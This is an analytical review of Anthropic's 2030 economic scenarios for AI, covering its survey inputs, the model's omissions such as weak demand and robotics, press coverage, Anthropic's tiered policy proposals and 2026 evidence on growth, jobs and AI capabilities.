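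People also give much lower estimates for their own jobs. Among workers in cognitive occupations, answers to the eight-task question imply that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. But when these workers were asked what share of their own working hours would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they can, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure would give an affected share of 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. With the other answers unchanged, GDP would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path instead of 10.8 percent.

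Neither figure is clearly right. People know their own jobs better than they know contract law or software development, but they may be reluctant to think that AI could replace them at work. The 27 percent looks low compared with Anthropic's usage data, which already give cognitive occupations an average coverage of 22 percent. However, that measure includes tasks people use Claude for, whether or not Claude does them as well as a person would.

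*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public's answers with those of Anthropic employees. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, while 5 percent of US workers expected the same. The employees also reported larger time savings, with 59 percent saying that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of the adults who use AI at work.

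A Korean summary of that study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 Anthropic employees' answers imply median GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. Beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of the gap. Since these beliefs are meant to describe present-day AI, much of the difference in 2030 forecasts may come from employees already using AI more productively.

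### Expectations the model worked out for people

Korinek and colleagues did not ask respondents to forecast the growth and unemployment outcomes in their table, although NPR wrote that the average respondent "projects" a boost to growth and substantial disruption. A respondent could expect AI to do six of the eight tasks and still think the economy will grow at 2 percent.

Many people do seem to hold such views. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the public and four expert groups (economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasts) directly about economic growth. The median forecast was 2.5 percent a year in every group, even though all five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Using its survey respondents' answers, Anthropic's model produces average growth of about 4 percent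 a year from mid-2026, with 5.3 percent in the final year.

Economists in that study expected growth of only 3.5 percent even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Anthropic's survey can't measure this disagreement, because it uses the same model to calculate the economic effects for every respondent.

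The evidence on jobs fits the model somewhat better. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work anticipate higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among the public and Anthropic staff. At least some respondents must therefore have answered a question about unemployment, but the scenarios paper doesn't include the question or compare the answers with the model's results.

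The model probably overstates unemployment for a given answer about how long a job search takes. A respondent who says eight months presumably means the whole search, but the model uses the answer only to set the difficulty of changing occupation and then adds the effect of fewer openings in cognitive jobs.

### Using the scenario explorer

The interactive tool lets visitors give their own answers on the same five subjects, labeled capabilities, adoption, autonomy, productivity and adjustment. Autonomy is the automation share, and adjustment is the time it takes to find a new job. The tool then shows the economy these answers imply for 2030 and compares the answers with the survey responses. The results include GDP, pay and unemployment in the two groups of occupations, how many people have to change occupation, and how income is divided between workers and owners of capital.

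The five questions don't cover the four inputs missing from the survey, but Korinek and colleagues say users can change these too. Nothing users enter changes the model's basic structure, in which AI affects only cognitive occupations and better AI never speeds up improvement in AI itself.

The next table shows the results of changing one answer while keeping the others at the survey medians. The figures come from the paper's exact equations without labor market frictions, so the tool's results would differ somewhat.

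| Answer changed | GDP if low | GDP if high | Average wage if low | Average wage if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (m = 0.20 or 0.59) | +4.7 | +14.9 | +1.7 | +5.1 |
| Adoption (d = 0.22 or 0.61) | +5.7 | +17.3 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Autonomy (ψ = 0.25 or 0.65) | +8.8 | +12.4 | +4.9 | +2.9 |
| Productivity (a = 0.09 or 1.02) | +6.2 | +17.2 | −1.6 | +11.4 |

All results are percentages above or below the no-AI path, and the low and high values are the survey's quartiles. When every answer is set to its median, GDP is 10.8 percent higher and the average wage is 3.8 percent higher.

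Autonomy is the only answer that moves GDP and wages in opposite directions, because automation brings in more capital but also raises its rental price. Productivity has the largest effect on wages, and a low enough value makes them fall. The adjustment answer isn't in the table because it has no effect when everyone finds work immediately. In the full model, a longer search raises unemployment and lowers GDP.

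The model gives an implausible result for anyone who thinks AI saves no time. Both "about the same time" and "it takes longer" count as a gain of zero, because people could avoid a loss by not using AI. With the other answers at their medians, GDP ends 5 percent above its no-AI path, although AI has made nothing cheaper. The model automates the tasks anyway, and the economy adds capital to do them. The average wage falls 3 percent and the rental price of capital rises 4 percent, so firms would save money by giving the work back to people.

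The paper gives a condition for when firms would do this, but the published equations don't apply it. About 30 percent of respondents gave one of these two answers. Most of them would probably have a below-median GDP gain either way, so the median of 8.6 percent may not change much. The lower quartile of 3 percent is probably too high.

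## What the model leaves out and how that could change the results

Korinek and colleagues list many forces that their model omits, including weak consumer demand and catastrophes. Nobody has yet added them to it, so the table shows only how each would probably change the paper's results for 2030.

| Omission | GDP | Workers' pay | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less spending after layoffs | Lower | Lower | Higher |
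| Spending on data centers | Higher while it lasts | Higher | Lower |
| Investors requiring higher returns when growth is fast | Lower | Lower | Little change |
| Shortages of computing capacity | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
| AI improving machines already in use | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Capable robots | Higher | Lower in physical jobs | Higher |
| Lasting earnings losses after displacement | Slightly lower | Lower | Unclear |
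| Government support for workers | Unclear | Higher | Lower |
| Political resistance to AI | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
| Financial crisis | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Catastrophe | Lower | Lower | Unclear |

### When lost pay reduces spending

In the model, the economy sells everything it can produce. Nolan objects that this leaves out whether people can afford to buy it all. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job to AI and cancels a kitchen renovation. Her contractor then has less work and doesn't hire another electrician. That electrician spends less, so local shops cut staff, who then spend less too. Layoffs can spread this way to jobs that AI can't do.

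If customers stopped spending, the occupations that are supposed to take in displaced workers would suffer. In the extreme scenario, total labor income holds up only because pay outside cognitive work rises by a third. Employers in those occupations would not raise pay that much without that spending.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and the owners of capital save much of their income. AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could raise output by 10 percent. But output falls if the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed.

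Suppose output is $100, of which $40 goes to the owners of capital. Workers spend all their pay, so the owners' $40 has to equal the rest of demand, which is the owners' consumption plus investment. In the model, that part of demand doesn't grow if the interest rate stays the same, so capital income stays at $40. If capital's share of output then rises to 43 percent, output falls to about $93, and workers earn $53 instead of $60.

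Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, uses a simpler model without investment. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. People also spend $38 regardless of income, so

output = 38 / (0.8 − 0.7 × labor share)

which gives 100 at a labor share of 60 percent. Putting the income shares from Anthropic's scenarios into both models shows what could happen if nothing made up for the lost spending:

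| Output at the start of 2030, no-AI path = 100 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 101.6 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Fornaro and Wolf's rule | 98.5 | 91.1 | 73.0 |
| Imas's formula | 98.9 | 93.3 | 78.6 |

These are worst cases. Imas's formula ignores the extra shopping that lower prices encourage, and Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. People keep finding new things to buy, and governments would probably step in, but weak demand could still make growth disappointing.

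Anthropic's scenarios also include a lot of investment, which adds to demand. In the substantial scenario, wages are about $20 trillion in 2030, and building and replacing capital costs roughly another $12 trillion a year. If workers spent all their pay, their spending and this investment would equal 89 percent of GDP, compared with 84 percent without AI. In the extreme scenario, the total would exceed GDP, so the country would have to import the difference.

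A shortage of demand therefore seems more likely after the building boom than during it, unless companies expect weak sales and never start building. Companies hold back in this way in Fornaro and Wolf's model when the interest rate is fixed. Automation makes investment more attractive, but the prospect of low sales cancels the effect.

### Why companies might automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to show that companies could see that layoffs threaten sales and still replace workers with AI. In its example, replacing a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30 saves $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.

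A company with many competitors bears almost none of that $35, so it keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $70. If the companies could act together, they would stop at $35. With the costs in this model, competition leads them to automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits.

The example assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products and that wages don't change. In a version with flexible wages, excessive automation starts later but still happens. The figures are only illustrative, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

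Weak sales might also speed up automation. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), falling demand reduces profit margins, and companies respond by adopting AI faster, which lowers demand further. New human tasks can stop this spiral if they appear quickly enough, but Anthropic's extreme scenario has no new tasks.

### What central banks and governments could do

A central bank can cut interest rates to encourage investment and spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, this can turn the slump into a boom, and workers eventually consume more than they did before AI, even though their share of income is smaller.

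But rate cuts have two drawbacks. In the early years, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, because AI has reduced the demand for labor. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank then has to choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Later, when the investment boom ends, interest rates may already be too low to cut much further. Fornaro and Wolf simulate an economy where safe bonds initially pay about 0.5 percent after inflation, and find that rates eventually reach zero and some unemployment remains.

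Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026). During a productivity boom, she said, rate cuts may not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. She thought education and workforce policies might work better.

Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidizing employment or cutting labor taxes. Either would reduce inflation by lowering employers' costs, and would give workers more to spend. But in an economy already at full employment, the subsidy would push up interest rates and crowd out investment.

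Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead favor a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other companies lose to the automation. They find that a universal basic income would raise living standards without changing the incentive to automate. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, which would give the public a share of the growing capital income.

The investment firm Citadel is less worried, according to Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026). It thinks a lasting slump would require AI to replace almost all labor, with little new investment and no response from fiscal policy. The first condition is too strict, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model a three-point rise in capital's share is enough to cause such a slump if policy doesn't react. But Citadel is right that the worst case would happen only if governments did very little.

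### Spending on data centers

Several reviewers asked Anthropic to make clearer that the model omits the demand created by building data centers. In the model, a new data center raises GDP when it starts producing something, but construction crews and equipment makers earn money from it long before that, and their spending supports other jobs.

This demand is already large. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevao (2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI.

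Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute doesn't think AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025. He expects that spending to be fragile, and thinks rising share prices have so far supported consumer spending more than AI construction has. If he is right, a fall in technology shares could reduce demand even while companies continue to build.

### Returns to capital

The model also leaves out the link between fast growth and the return that savers require. A small increase in that return would change the model's wage results.

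Without AI, the net return to capital is 6.5 percent. In the paper's reruns, the average wage gain disappears when that return reaches about 7.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 9.3 percent in the extreme one. If each percentage point of lasting growth adds two points to the return, as in the textbook formula, the gain would disappear with 0.4 points of extra annual growth in the substantial scenario and 1.4 points in the extreme one. By 2030, growth is 3.4 points above normal in the substantial scenario and 13.4 points in the extreme one.

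The effect would be smaller if people expected the boom to be short or if foreign investors supplied the money. Income shifting toward people who save more could also lower returns. Cook expects a similar pattern for interest rates, with AI investment perhaps raising them now and greater inequality lowering them later. The scenarios end in 2030, probably while investment is still high, so the omission makes their average wage gains look too optimistic.

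### Computing capacity and older machines

The model has only one kind of capital, and each scenario sets AI use in advance, so a shortage of chips or electricity can't slow adoption. In reality, a shortage would reduce both GDP growth and the number of displaced workers.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete faster than most capital. In the model, capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, while Fornaro and Wolf use 15 percent. In the substantial scenario, AI leads to about $16 trillion of additional capital by 2030. Replacing what wears out would cost $0.8 trillion a year at the lower rate and $2.4 trillion at the higher one. The entire GDP gain is $2.8 trillion, so at the higher rate little of it would be left as income. Applying the higher rate to all of the additional capital exaggerates the problem, since some of it would be buildings, but the rise in GDP probably still overstates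 how much richer people become.

The model also leaves out the improvements AI could make to machines and software that already did some of the economy's work before 2024, such as warehouse conveyors and payment systems. This omission makes the results too pessimistic.

If AI made all of this older capital 10 percent more productive, TFP would rise by almost 4 percent, more than it does in the substantial scenario. The average wage would rise by about 6 percent. The labor share would rise by nearly 2 percentage points, because cheaper machine work would leave buyers with more to spend on work that people do. These figures follow from the paper's equations, but nobody knows whether AI could improve so many machines by 2030.

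### Robots and unpaid work

Korinek and colleagues end the scenarios in 2030 largely because the model doesn't allow for rapid advances in robotics.

Capable robots would raise output, but they would also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers move into in the model. In the extreme scenario, those occupations need 39 percent more workers. If robots did a tenth of the work there and created no new tasks, the increase would fall to about 32 percent. Pay in those occupations would rise less, and more people would be out of work.

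The model also leaves out what people do with AI at home. If someone uses AI to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant, GDP may fall even though the person is better off. GDP therefore misses some of the benefits of AI, though this doesn't make the GDP forecast wrong.

### Differences between workers

In the model, people who change occupation lose nothing by starting over, although displaced workers usually take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent.

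These losses affect the people who bear them more than they affect the national totals. In the extreme scenario, nearly 5 percent of the labor force moves out of cognitive work by 2030. If these people earned 15 percent less than they would have in their old jobs without AI, total labor income would end about 2 percent below its no-AI path instead of half a percent above it. In the substantial scenario, total labor income would be less than half a percent below the paper's result. The losses could also last long after 2030, when the simulation ends.

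The model also leaves out the effect of age on job prospects, giving a 22-year-old without experience the same chance of finding work as a 55-year-old manager. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. AI may be part of the reason, since it can do much of the research and writing that companies used to give to junior staff.

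The model treats the whole country as one labor market, so it leaves out the mismatch between where jobs are lost and where workers are needed. Unemployment could therefore be higher than the model projects. A city that depends on insurance offices may lose many jobs while another city is short of electricians, and moving is difficult for people with homes and families.

### Politics, crises and catastrophes

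The model leaves out government responses. Retraining could make it easier for workers to change occupation, and public support could keep displaced workers spending. Voters or professional bodies might also resist AI. If their resistance held diffusion at 0.40 instead of 0.60 in the extreme scenario, AI would perform 20 percent of task instances instead of 30 percent. Fewer people would lose their jobs, but the economy would gain less.

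The scenarios also follow smooth curves, with no recessions. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI can cause productivity and unemployment to rise and fall in cycles without any outside shock. The paper also predicts a 23 percent loss of employment, half of it within five years, whereas employment in Anthropic's extreme scenario falls by about 8 percent relative to the no-AI path.

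The AI industry's borrowing could start a financial crisis. Suppliers have issued bonds backed by computer hardware and data center leases, and investment could stop abruptly if lenders lose confidence, according to AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*. A crash would reduce demand and make capital harder to obtain, and both would hold down wages.

Nolan reports that Ben Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth, one of which is that there are no major AI-related cyber incidents. A serious attack could slow adoption by destroying trust. An even larger catastrophe could outweigh every other effect discussed here, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

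### What the outside economists criticized

Anthropic thanks 18 economists for comments on a draft. It says that in response it added the possibility that AI raises the return to capital, and let pay in cognitive occupations diverge from pay elsewhere.

Without the first change, the average wage gain in the extreme scenario would be about three times as large. Without the second, the model could not show cognitive workers losing pay while electricians gain.

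Other criticisms remain unresolved, including that the model doesn't follow individual workers, that occupations exposed to AI may not shrink, and that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows.

Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. One reviewer, Moll, has bet $40,000 that US GDP per person will not grow 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and another skeptic put up $240,000 against $60,000 from three people on the other side, so the skeptics come out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, they would lose by the start of 2030.

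Jones's other research also makes the scenario look remote. Coey cites a figure from Jones's paper with Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040.

The scenario's GDP figure is fairly described as a thought experiment, because it requires more than half of the country's output to go into new capital. That description fits the job losses less well, because employers' need for cognitive workers doesn't depend on how much capital the economy adds. Large job losses could therefore come with much slower growth.

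Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. Anthropic describes it as a world in which AI's effect is hard to see in national statistics, but AI investment already shows up there. That investment doesn't prove that the scenario is too modest, because companies can spend heavily on data centers that add little to productivity. The reviewers' case would be stronger if AI were also making output per worker grow faster.

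## How the paper was received and what Anthropic uses it for

Most people who heard about the scenarios learned of them from the news, and reporters differed in how many of the three they described. Brown's Axios article, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, stayed close to the paper. She gave results for all three scenarios, starting with the modest one, and listed what they leave out, including recessions, robots, political resistance and catastrophes. She also warned that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs of which path the economy is on.

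NPR's story, which Michigan Public carried, covered only the modest and extreme scenarios, omitting the substantial one, which is closest to what the typical survey respondent's answers imply. The story reported that the authors make no prediction, but it did not mention what the model leaves out.

Nolan described all three in Fortune and quoted Anthropic's own list of omissions. She covered doubts, including those of Moll and Imas about double-digit growth, at greater length than the others did. She concluded that the data so far look more like a slower version of the internet age.

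Euronews based its 2026 headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment*, on the extreme scenario alone. The word "could" made this a possibility rather than a forecast, and the summary below the headline mentioned the full range.

Other headlines presented the scenarios as predictions. The News International used *Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026). The Tom's Guide headline, *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, continues with an economy that "gets 32% richer while workers get left behind", which is the GDP figure from the extreme scenario, without the label. On the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the summary of 鲍's article *Anthropic又发文* has GDP doubling in the substantial scenario, but only the growth rate doubles, as 鲍 explains later in the article. Doubling GDP from its mid-2026 level would bring it to about $63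 trillion by 2030, compared with $36 trillion in the scenario.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* reported an unemployment rate of nearly 30 percent. That figure is in none of the scenarios and apparently came from pushing the interactive tool to its limits. Gizmodo's main complaint was that the model leaves out human extinction. The night before the release, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues do list catastrophic risks among the model's omissions.

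Some of the confusion starts with Anthropic, which reassures visitors to the tool's page that unemployment stays within historical ranges "in most scenarios". That means two of the three scenarios, and since they have no probabilities attached, the count doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is.

### What Anthropic's leaders had said before

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his best-known warning in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

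Only the extreme scenario reaches that range, ending near the bottom of it at 11.9 percent. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to compare because the model doesn't separate junior workers from senior ones. In the extreme scenario, total cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent.

In the Axios article's account of the job losses, companies stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace workers with AI. This resembles the model, in which firms rely on normal departures before they lay anyone off. But Axios describes the change as coming almost overnight, while the extreme scenario spreads it over three and a half years.

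Amodei's emphasis shifted several times over the following year, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, at a press briefing with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he turned to the Jevons paradox, according to Fortune (2026). The paradox is named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal more useful. Amodei argued that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he was gloomier again and suggested that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

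Amodei's May argument conflicts with his own company's model. Workers who produce ten times as much stay fully employed only if customers want ten times as much. With the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost makes customers want about 3.2 times as much (the square root of 10), leaving aside any rise in their incomes, and roughly a third of the workers could supply that. Amodei could still be right about individual occupations where customers respond strongly to price.

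McCrory explained in a July 2026 essay why large job losses had not appeared. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and McCrory found that it had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the O*NET database includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors. He did see weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had contrasted Amodei's warning with Anthropic's analysis of 2 million Claude conversations, which found that AI mostly helped people do their jobs.

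Lichtenberg thinks McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original warning. The data do weaken the early part of the warning, since its one-to-five-year window had opened by then, but they are much less informative about 2030. McCrory expected no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI within a year, and even in the extreme scenario, AI performs only about 4.5 percent of labor's task instances by mid-2027. An occupation can also shrink long before AI handles all of its tasks. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI does about 43 percent of cognitive work by itself, which is enough to push unemployment into Amodei's range.

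In the September paper, Korinek, McCrory and their colleagues offer two explanations for the quiet labor market without choosing between them: the effects of AI may stay small, or a much larger change may have only just begun.

Clark expects AI to improve very fast but spread slowly. None of the three scenarios matches this view, because AI's abilities and its use rise together in all of them, but the model can still represent it. If the extreme scenario's AI spread only as far as in the modest one, with diffusion at 0.20, the paper's exact equations would put GDP about 12 percent above its no-AI path at full employment and the labor share at about 55 percent. Both figures are much closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one. A fourth scenario like this would have been useful, especially since Clark leads the institute that published the paper.

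### A company modeling the effects of its own product

CNN (2025) wrote that Amodei's first warning felt "more like an ad than a PSA" and called on AI companies to show their work. Predictions of enormous disruption do advertise a powerful product, but Anthropic could also benefit from playing disruption down, since talk of mass unemployment invites regulation and may put off customers. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the paper's results carefully, but gives little indication of whether they overstate or understate the disruption.

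A more concrete problem is that the starting value for the affected share depends on how people use Claude, and other measures of exposure give different answers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures. They differed most for the jobs people worry about, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, and measures of what AI could do in theory were consistently higher than measures of actual use. That gap matters for Anthropic's scenarios, which start from a measure of use but take their 2030 values from theoretical ratings.

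According to Nolan, Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they generalize from their own part of the economy to the rest of it, a bias unrelated to sales. Anthropic could be making this mistake, since it relied partly on its own experience with AI to estimate the gain per instance.

In the paper's favor, Anthropic has published the model's equations and inputs. Outsiders can rerun it with less favorable inputs and find, for example, that the average wage falls in the substantial scenario if AI saves little on each task. They can also catch errors, such as where the paper understates how much everyone else gains after cognitive workers are compensated.

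Anthropic credits the outside review with two changes, a higher return to capital and separate wages for the two groups. Both make the results look worse for cognitive workers, so a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to add them. But the review could have been more independent. Some reviewers, including Tonetti and Ben Jones, have written papers with the authors, and Anthropic summarizes the remaining criticisms without saying who made them.

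Better data would help more than another round of review. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its *Economic Policy Framework* that data from a single company cannot give the full picture. It supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use AI and how this affects workers.

### The economists' statement

Two months before the paper came out, many economists asked for this kind of research in a short statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 people signed it on 13 July 2026, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford were among the organizers.

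The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. It therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to begin studying the economics of such AI now and building institutions that steer it toward helping people.

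The signatories did not endorse any forecast or specific policy, which is probably why people with very different expectations could sign. Acemoglu, whose productivity estimates are among the lowest, signed, and so did Brynjolfsson, who has said some of those estimates puzzle him. Korinek compared economists' position to driving in fog.

### Anthropic's policy proposals

Anthropic published its framework in June, three months before the scenarios. It is a set of US policies in three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

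| Unemployment | Main proposals | Scenarios near this level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Capital accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for retaining workers, training grants | Modest and substantial |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for workers in hard-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits run out, limits on the pace of displacement | Extreme |
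| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, more public investment in work such as care and teaching | None, unless the extreme scenario continues |

Anthropic is least certain about the third tier. It lists a universal basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and taxes on AI use as candidates, but doesn't yet advocate any of them. The extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is above the peak after the financial crisis but below the 14.8 percent of April 2020, so whether the scenario belongs in this tier depends on which peak is used as the threshold.

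Unemployment is a poor trigger for policy responses to some of the changes in the scenarios. In the substantial scenario, almost 4 percent of national income shifts from workers to owners of capital while unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labor force participation and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

The capital accounts are meant to address that shift. The federal government already makes an initial deposit in accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend the accounts, first to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, and allow AI companies' shares to fund part of them. Anthropic recognizes that such accounts grow slowly. At the extreme scenario's net return of 8.3 percent, $1,000 deposited in mid-2026 would be worth about $1,320 at the start of 2030, and an account would need about $120,000 to yield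 $10,000 a year.

Wage insurance would work sooner. It temporarily tops up the income of people who lose a job and take a lower-paying one. Anthropic cites US evidence that the program can pay for itself by getting people back to work, but also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

Although Anthropic sells AI, it would support regulation and incentives to slow displacement if disruption reaches the second tier, but only if they apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. Waiting until unemployment reaches 10 percent could mean acting late, since in the extreme scenario AI's share of task instances rises from 17 to 30 percent in the final year alone.

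Paying for the larger programs could be harder than Clark suggests. He told NPR that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that they should "get ready to spend". But the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, and in Anthropic's framework AI shifts income toward capital. If taxes took 25 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income, then for every $100 of GDP on the no-AI path, revenue would be $21 without AI and about $26 in the extreme scenario. The extra $5 is less than half of what it would cost to restore cognitive workers' income. Governments could raise taxes on capital, but that might discourage some of the investment behind the growth.

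### What the model can add to policy

Anthropic says the model, together with its other research, will inform which studies of labor market disruption it funds and which policies it proposes. McCrory told Brown that the purpose of scenarios is to plan for them, and that people have some control over which one happens.

The model is already useful for some proposals. Easier licensing and better training would raise the search discount, so a user can see how much these changes would reduce unemployment. Limits on the pace of AI adoption would lower diffusion. A subsidy for keeping workers could lower the automation share if it led companies to use AI alongside people.

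The model is of little use for evaluating the more expensive proposals. Wage insurance has no role in it because people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one. Unemployment benefits can't support the economy because spending doesn't affect output, and capital accounts make no difference because the model doesn't track who owns the capital. Korinek and colleagues say future versions could distinguish workers by skill, experience and region. That would help with evaluating wage insurance, but evaluating the other two would also require modeling how households save and spend.

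## What evidence from 2026 says about the assumptions

Korinek and colleagues expect data from the next few years to show which scenario the economy is in, since researchers can at least partly measure most of the model's inputs. AI is far more capable in December 2026 than in 2025, when the paper's evidence on AI use ends. But businesses seem to be adopting it slowly, and the economic results so far fit all three scenarios.

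### Why the scenarios still look alike

If everyone who lost a job found another immediately, GDP growth over 2026 would be 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.7 percent in the substantial one and 3.8 percent in the extreme one, according to the paper's equations. US growth often changes by as much as the gaps between these figures from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. The average wage would be within 0.3 percent of what it would have been without AI in every scenario.

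The labor share doesn't help yet either. In the extreme scenario it falls by about 0.6 percentage points in the second half of 2026, but the official measure initially showed a 0.9-point drop in a single quarter earlier in the year, which the government later revised. Job losses would also be hard to see. Even in the extreme scenario, the number of cognitive workers employers want falls by only 0.7 percent in those six months, and employers could make that cut by not replacing about one in six of the workers who normally leave.

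Official unemployment fell from 4.3 percent in January to 4.2 percent in June and 4 percent in November, partly because people left the labor force. In all three scenarios, it rises. The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is still weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but this is hard to compare with the model because the model has no young workers. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in those occupations as mixed.

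The differences should be easier to see by the start of 2028. These are the values the scenarios imply for that date, with the results again calculated at full employment:

| Start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gain per instance (a), in logs | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
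| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Labor share, percent of national income | 59.7 | 58.7 | 56.1 |

Growth of 7 percent would be a clear sign that AI was speeding up the economy, but growth of 3.3 percent would not, since the economy grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the substantial scenario does not exceed the 1999 rate until 2029.

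### What AI can do

The best-known measure of AI's abilities is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued until the start of 2030, models could do software projects that would take one person more than 15 years.

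This progress is much faster than the affected share requires in any scenario. Even its extreme value for 2030 is no higher than the share of work that raters in 2023 thought language models could help with. However, a time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can handle, while the affected share measures how many kinds of work it can help with. A model that can complete a week-long programming task may still be of little use to a sales manager.

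METR's newer tasks show some of that unevenness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Much of the work in the economic model's cognitive occupations, such as managing people or advising clients, can't be checked this way.

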